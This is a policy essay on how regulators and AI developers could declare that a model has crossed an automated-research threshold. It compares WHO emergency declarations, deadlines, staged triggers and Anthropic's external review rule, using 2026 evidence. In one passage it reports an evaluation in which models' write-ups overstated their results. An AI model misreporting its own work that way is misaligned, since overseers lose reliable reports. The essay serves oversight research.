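WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when the disease had killed almost 1,000 people. Emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that declaring an emergency would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking found the delay unjustifiable. Ebola eventually killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, though nobody can say how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved.

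The 48-hour limit for resolving disagreements did not help, because it starts only after the Director-General has formed a preliminary view and consulted the country. Such a limit does not stop an official from avoiding a disagreement altogether.

WHO faced the opposite criticism over its handling of influenza in 2009. It declared an emergency on 25 April, within days of learning that a new H1N1 virus was spreading in Mexico and the United States, and a pandemic on 11 June. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine, some of it under contracts that the pandemic declaration activated. The virus was milder than they had feared. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and causing a waste of public money, and journalists reported that some of WHO's influenza advisers had done paid work for drug companies. An independent review later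 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision.

H1N1 met WHO's definition of a pandemic, which depended on how far a virus had spread and not on how ill it made people, so the declaration was not quite a false alarm. But governments had attached expensive consequences to the word because they expected a much deadlier disease. An AI threshold could fail in the same way. A model might double the pace of research, as the definition requires, and the resulting halt might still be out of proportion to the danger.

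Officials who remembered the criticism of 2009 may have been slower to act in 2014. If so, the 2014 failure came partly from the 2009 one, and a stricter deadline would have fixed only part of the problem.

Stocking's panel recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could warn the world without declaring a full emergency. A draft of the 2024 amendments included one, an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency, according to Devex. An earlier review committee had warned that such a level would not cure countries' failure to act on WHO's advice. Countries dropped the alert from the final text and added only a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". An event qualifies if it is already an international emergency, comes from a communicable disease and meets all of these conditions:

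- It is spreading widely to and within multiple countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

Think Global Health links the new level to the slow response to COVID-19. The words "at high risk" usefully let the Director-General act on a forecast, as Anthropic can when it expects a doubling it has not yet observed. But adding a higher level seems an odd way to address officials' hesitation to declare the lower one. It would have done little in June 2014, when officials were reluctant to declare even an ordinary emergency. At best, it makes an ordinary emergency look less drastic by comparison.

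### What happens when the deadline passes

Depending on the law, a missed deadline can lead to no declaration, an automatic declaration, a provisional declaration or referral to a third body. Each result gives the developer a different reason to cooperate or stall.

Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and a declaration would cost its developer $600 million. If a regulator with all the evidence would declare with probability 0.8, a developer that cooperates expects to lose 0.8 × $600 million = $480 million. A developer that stalls keeps the regulator from deciding before the deadline.

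If a missed deadline means no declaration, a developer can avoid the loss a declaration would bring by stalling, for example by arguing about confidentiality until the deadline passes.

If a missed deadline triggers an automatic declaration, stalling costs a developer $600 million, $120 million more than cooperating. A developer whose model has not crossed the threshold has even more reason to hurry, since a regulator with all the evidence would declare its model crossed only 10% of the time. But the declaration would also follow when the regulator caused the delay, so a regulator that wanted to hurt a company could do so by not answering.

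A provisional declaration imposes lighter duties until someone makes a final decision. If tighter security and monitoring cost the developer $2 million a day, they would take 240 days to reach the $480 million it expects to lose from a decision. A developer that could prolong the dispute for six months and then release a successor might willingly pay that daily cost. Provisional duties therefore need to become more expensive over time or lead to a final decision on a fixed date. They also need an end date to protect the developer, as with WHO's temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

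Referral works only if the third body is quick and about as strict as the first. If it would also declare with probability 0.8, the developer gains only time by stalling, but if that probability is 0.5, the expected loss falls to $300 million and stalling saves $180 million. The third body must also have a duty to decide, because otherwise it may leave the question unresolved too.

The table shows how strong the developer's reason to stall would be under each trigger.

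| If the deadline passes | Two-key | Rebuttable | Any-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declaration | Strong: one missing key is enough | Strong: the declaration lapses while the rebuttal is unresolved | Moderate: the developer has to keep evidence from every body |
| Automatic declaration | Weak once the process starts, but strong reason never to start it | Weak: an unfinished rebuttal fails | Weak: withholding evidence leads to a declaration |
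| Provisional declaration | Strong if the provisional duties are cheap | Strong if they are lighter than the duties already in force | Strong if they replace a full declaration |
| Referral | Moderate: the developer gains time but loses its veto | Strong if the third body is more lenient | Weak if the declaration stays in force meanwhile |

Under a two-key trigger, a deadline for the verifier has no effect if the developer never declares that the threshold has been crossed. An automatic declaration at the end of the process gives the developer another reason not to start it.

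European merger control sensibly makes whichever side causes a delay bear the consequences. Companies generally cannot complete a large merger until the European Commission clears it. If the Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as cleared. But if the companies hold back information and the Commission has to demand it by formal decision, the time limit stops running until they provide it.

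An AI law could copy this, but only if the developer had to wait, as merging companies do. A developer that could keep using its model for research during the pause would benefit from pausing the deadline, so the restrictions in force during the dispute matter at least as much as the deadline's length.

The time limit also needs a starting date that neither side can postpone. Anthropic's 30 days for publishing a risk analysis start when Anthropic reaches a conclusion, so Anthropic can postpone them, and WHO's 48 hours have a similar weakness. The Digital Markets Act sets a better starting date by tying a company's two months for notification to its own user and revenue figures. For automated AI research, the time limit could start when a developer first uses a new model internally, which the developer's records would show.

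### What delay costs when capability grows exponentially

If some measure of capability doubles every T days, a deadlock of w days lets it grow by a factor of

2^(w/T).

The most widely used measure, METR's time horizon, is based on task length. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table also uses 105 days, a middle value.

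| Length of deadlock | Growth if T = 131 days | T = 105 days | T = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (WHO's consultation limit) | 1.01× | 1.01× | 1.02× |
| 14 days (the EU AI Office's time to answer an alert) | 1.08× | 1.10× | 1.12× |
| 60 days | 1.37× | 1.49× | 1.60× |
| 150 days (a Digital Markets Act investigation) | 2.2× | 2.7× | 3.2× |
| 240 days (the break-even point for cheap provisional duties) | 3.6× | 4.9× | 6.5× |

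With the middle value, the time horizon grows by about half during a 60-day deadlock. If the disputed model could complete 20-hour tasks when the dispute began, its successors would be able to complete 30-hour tasks by the end. The disputed model itself might not change, but its developer would have had 60 more days to use it to build the next one.

That may be too low for a company that is automating its research. If progress runs s times as fast as the trend, the exponent becomes s × w/T. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical pace, which would mean 2.2× growth in 60 days instead of 1.5×. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace gives growth of 1.7× to 3.3×. These figures assume that growth in the time horizon speeds up by the same factor as overall progress, which it may not.

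The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the 105-day doubling time by 10% either way would put the 60-day figure between 1.43× and 1.55×. The time horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The formula is therefore more reliable for estimating how much a deadlock adds than for determining whether a model has reached a particular time horizon.

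The same growth in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because models passed through this easier range after 2023, the trend may overstate how fast the horizon will grow for longer tasks.

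The time horizon also leaves out much of what researchers do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project and so take longer than someone who knows it well. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. An eight-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs, so it doesn't mean the model can work alone for eight hours.

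In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. One critic proposed a two-month limit for OpenAI, which is well above that level at more than 300 working hours. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so this is a gap in the models' abilities that the doubling time doesn't show.

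*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a 60-day delay will add less to real research ability than we would expect from the 1.5× figure.

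These objections are good reasons not to treat 1.5× as a measure of danger, but they do less to justify long deadlocks, because the harm from delay may not grow smoothly. A two-month delay could matter little while models still need human researchers, but a great deal once they don't.

The formula can also help to set a deadline. The delay that allows growth by a factor of g is

w = T × log₂ g.

If a legislature will accept 10% growth during a dispute, and T is 105 days, the deadline should be about 14 days. That is just about feasible, because a time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. WHO's 48 hours would be enough to review existing results but not to run new tests. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the deadline would have to fall to about seven days, which is probably too short for a new evaluation. The regulator would then need to have the test results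 before the dispute began, or keep precautions in force until the tests finished.

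## Combining the designs in stages

A staged trigger begins with precautions that stay in force until the tests finish. Any one body can start this short, reversible response, such as a two-week pause on a developer's largest training runs. Several bodies must then confirm the crossing before a lasting response begins.

### What the second stage adds

Take the three bodies from the earlier examples, each with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Any one of them can start the pause. All three then run new tests, and the lasting response needs two of the three. The rates for the lasting response are

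detection: 0.992 × 0.896 ≈ 0.889

false alarms: 0.271 × 0.028 ≈ 0.008.

The short pause still has the any-of-three trigger's false-alarm rate of 0.271. If 10% of models have crossed the threshold, 29% of short pauses and 93% of lasting responses follow a real crossing.

The staged trigger confirms slightly fewer real crossings than a single two-of-three vote, which detects 89.6% of them. But it responds immediately to 99% of real crossings and lowers the rate of lasting false alarms from 2.8% to 0.8%.

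Multiplying the rates assumes that errors in the second round are independent of errors in the first. If the bodies only reread the same results, the final rates are the same as those of a two-of-three vote, because any two bodies that say "crossed" will already have started the pause. The reduction in false alarms comes entirely from the new tests.

The main drawback is the number of short pauses. If the bodies check every quarter, a developer whose models have not crossed the threshold would face 4 × 0.271, or about 1.1, false pauses a year. At two weeks each, these would total about 15 days. Five such developers would together face five or six false pauses a year.

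To see whether the pauses are worth having, compare this with a rule under which a declaration opens the same review but nothing stops until the review ends. Let s be the cost of a false short pause as a share of the cost of a false lasting response. Let w be the share of a missed crossing's harm that happens while the reviewers work, and let R again be how many times worse a miss is than a false lasting response. At a 10% prior, pausing is worthwhile when

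0.1 × 0.889 × w × R > 0.9 × 0.271 × s, or roughly w × R > 2.7 × s.

If a two-week pause is a tenth as harmful as a halt of several months, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false halt, the pause is justified only if w is at least 2.7%. A model that is helping to build its successor could plausibly do that much harm in two weeks. If a miss is no worse than a false halt, w has to be at least 27%, which makes the pause hard to justify.

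The pause also has to be reversible in practice. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, as OpenAI showed by holding back its largest planned run on Astra for about three weeks, but it can't recover the lost time if a rival kept working. Three hostile bodies could take turns triggering two-week pauses and stop work for six weeks, so the law should forbid a second pause on the same model without new evidence.

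A developer with a vote in the two-of-three review would need only one ally to block the lasting response. The developer should therefore be able to start a pause on its own model but have no vote in the review. The reviewers also need a deadline, and a default outcome for missing it that the developer can't exploit. If the pause lapsed when the reviewers were late, the developer would benefit from stalling.

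A design can stage the thresholds as well as the voting rule. Anthropic writes in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding duties, may be sensible. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two such levels. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power or human help.

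The first level could start a review, and the second could start a lasting response. But Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they don't assign anyone to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

### Anthropic's external review rule

Anthropic's policy already contains a trigger that combines several designs, although it starts a review rather than a pause. Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine a Risk Report when both of these conditions hold:

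- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that its readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide this alone.

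The Trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if these conditions don't hold.

The redaction condition is an any-party rule with four parties. If each had a 50% chance of objecting to heavy redactions, independently of the others, at least one would object 94% of the time. The chief executive and the officer work together, so their decisions may not be independent, but the Trust's objection alone is enough.

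The company alone controls the first condition. If the chief executive and the officer conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold, the mandatory review won't start even if all four parties object to the redactions. Apart from the Trust's separate power, the rule is a two-key trigger in which management holds the first key.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised the February 2026 version because independent review happened only "under narrow conditions". They also recount Anthropic's argument that its older policy gave it a reason not to declare thresholds, because a declaration could require very burdensome precautions or even a pause. The 2026 version removed much of that burden. But if Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it must still delay development as needed until it can make a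 strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. Because this commitment depends on Anthropic concluding that its model is highly capable, Anthropic still has an incentive to avoid that conclusion.

In April, after Williams and Freund wrote, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is the best part of the rule, because someone other than management can now start a review. But the Trust still relies largely on the company's briefings and reports to know when to request one, and the public would learn nothing from a private review.

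Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly on the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions. They can publish their disagreements as long as they keep confidential information secret, but the rule has no second stage in which they could change Anthropic's finding.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and wording, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

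A review of the August report's misalignment section had stricter terms than the policy describes. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

METR had much more access when it examined the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold, the policy required this review only if the Trust had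 requested it. METR's opinion had no formal effect on whether the threshold counted as crossed.

The public and private versions of the August report differed on this point. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A reader of the public version would not have known how close to 2 the speed-up might be. The redaction condition seems designed to catch this sort of omission, but it takes effect only after the company has declared a crossing.

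Anthropic could fix this by having a fact, rather than its own conclusion, trigger outside review. Its policy already requires Risk Reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and such a deployment could also trigger outside review. It would be easier to verify from the company's records than a doubling in the pace of progress.

### An expert panel or an automatic limit

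Two other proposals replace the vote among institutions. The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched a plan in which a panel of leading experts decides when an "intelligence explosion" has begun, using technical benchmarks as guidelines. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month after the panel's decision. It would use the month to draft treaties, and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The plan would turn a gradual process into a clear event that politicians could act on, and a leading country more than a month ahead could pause that long without losing its lead.

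The essay on OpenAI's red line instead proposes a halt once METR's time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. Because the trigger is a number, nobody would have to interpret the measurement.

A fixed number is easier to game than a panel's judgment. A developer could postpone the test, withhold its best internal model, or train a model that does badly on tasks like METR's but well on the company's own research. With the panel, developers have no single test to train against, but a government that wanted no pause could appoint sceptics to it. Both proposals depend on access to the developer's internal models.

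Measurement error is a serious problem for the automatic limit. METR's earlier set of tasks gave unreliable figures beyond 16 hours, and the two-month limit is about 330 working hours, roughly 20 times as long. That set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, the largest systematic error considered earlier, and the horizon doubles every 105 days, the halt comes about four months too early or too late. The success rate chosen also matters because the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% one.

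An automatic limit on the pace of progress could be triggered for the wrong reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A rule that declared a crossing at 1.9 times the old pace could have halted research because of a new training method, even if AI had not automated anything. Experts could have distinguished this acceleration from one caused by automation.

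Experts make mistakes too, and panel members who read the same company report will make many of the same ones. A panel's advantage is that it can ask what caused a number before acting on it.

Either trigger could fire late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to the 330-hour limit would take about 4.4 doublings, or 15 months at 105 days each, and AI could be speeding up research substantially for much of that time. A panel could act sooner, but its members might hesitate, as WHO officials did over Ebola, because a finding would stop the whole American frontier industry for a month. MacAskill also accepts that the plan helps only if the explosion takes months or a few years, since in a faster one the damage might come before the delegates meet.

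Both ideas would work better inside a staged trigger. A time horizon well below two months could start a review automatically, so that no institution had to risk making the first accusation. A standing panel could then decide whether the threshold had really been crossed. The measurement would not need to be precise, because an error would cause a review or a short pause rather than an indefinite halt.

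### Moving resources instead of stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, describes a conditional version of this idea. The government would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, policy would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI misuse, or wider use of existing models.

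This could make the short stage much cheaper, because computers that stop training a new model can serve paying customers instead of sitting idle. If that halved the cost of a false alarm in the earlier calculation, a short response would be worthwhile if at least about 1.4% of the harm would otherwise occur during the review, down from 2.7%.

The proposal is a weak trigger, though. CAISI would write guidelines that include the thresholds, but exceeding one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. No one has to declare a crossing by a deadline, so research continues if nobody acts. Fist and colleagues do not think the evidence yet justifies pacing, and they think the guidelines would mainly be useful for making government and industry plan ahead.

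They also argue that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate such a shift. That argument is good for a lasting reallocation across the economy but less persuasive for the first two weeks, when waiting for political agreement would defeat the purpose.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would help with the first stage. It would require developers to report any internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, even if the model is nowhere near doubling the pace of progress. The report could then start a review.

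### The evidence of autumn 2026

The evidence on automated research in autumn 2026 was mixed enough to make the choice of trigger matter.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covered work under human supervision. If that 26% took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. AI does help with the rest, so the true speed-up could be larger, but leading 26% of the work is far from replacing the whole research staff.

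Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) is the strongest evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

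OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Agents that fail at more than half of such short tasks can't replace a research staff, although their success rate doubled in seven months.

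These three sources make it fairly clear that no model had met Anthropic's substitution test. They provide much less evidence about the acceleration test, which a company could meet while people still did most of the work.

METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic is directly relevant to that test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to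 further acceleration.

Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 35% to 55% chance that the pace had at least doubled. That range doesn't account for the choice of benchmark and baseline, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Researchers also disagree about how to convert productivity into progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through more productive staff would take about ten times the improvement it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that doing research labour about five times as fast would be enough. If staff were four times as productive, Anthropic would be far from the threshold on its own estimate and close to it on Redwood's.

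*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Ajeya Cotra personally thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the study or see its redacted parts.

The table applies each trigger to Anthropic's acceleration test. It assumes that METR, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute are the outside bodies, and that the law gives them the power to declare that the threshold has been crossed.

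| Trigger | What has to happen | Likely outcome (author's analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-key | Anthropic declares, then a regulator confirms | Not crossed, because Anthropic has not declared |
| Rebuttable | A regulator declares, and Anthropic fails to disprove it | Crossed if the regulator acts, otherwise not crossed |
| Any-party | One body declares | Probably crossed in early November, with the full response starting at once |
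| Staged | One body declares, then two of three confirm after new tests | A short pause in early November, with the lasting response uncertain |

The two-key result is the most certain. Anthropic came close to declaring that the threshold had been crossed but did not, so a regulator would not have been asked to confirm METR's estimate.

Under the rebuttable trigger, Anthropic could cite Epoch's experiment, the 1.4 estimate and its own 26% figure. These are real reasons for doubt, but if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic would have to show that the probability of a crossing was below about 9%. It would struggle to do so after saying in its private report that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible. The design's weakness is that the regulator would first have to challenge a leading American company on the basis of a disputed estimate.

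Under the any-party design, the outcome depends on whether METR would treat "plausible" as grounds for a declaration. METR might refuse, since it also stressed its uncertainty and needs Anthropic's cooperation for future studies. If METR or any other body did declare the threshold crossed, Anthropic would face the full response even though the evidence put the odds of a crossing close to even.

Even at a 40% probability that the threshold has been crossed, treating it as crossed has the lower expected loss if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so a miss might have done little immediate harm, while a halt of several months would have been very expensive. The same evidence could reasonably justify a two-week pause but not a long halt, and the staged trigger is the only one of the four that allows the shorter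 response without the longer one.

Two weeks would not have been enough for the review, however, because METR's study took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. If every false pause lasted that long, a developer would lose about 85 days a year instead of 15. Without a pause, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.7 during such a study, or 2.8 if progress were twice as fast as the trend.

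The other two bodies would also need to see what METR saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a reviewer with a duty of confidentiality. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that outsiders rely almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies for information about automated research. A two-week review would be possible only if the law gave all three bodies continuous access to the developer's internal data before any of them made a declaration.
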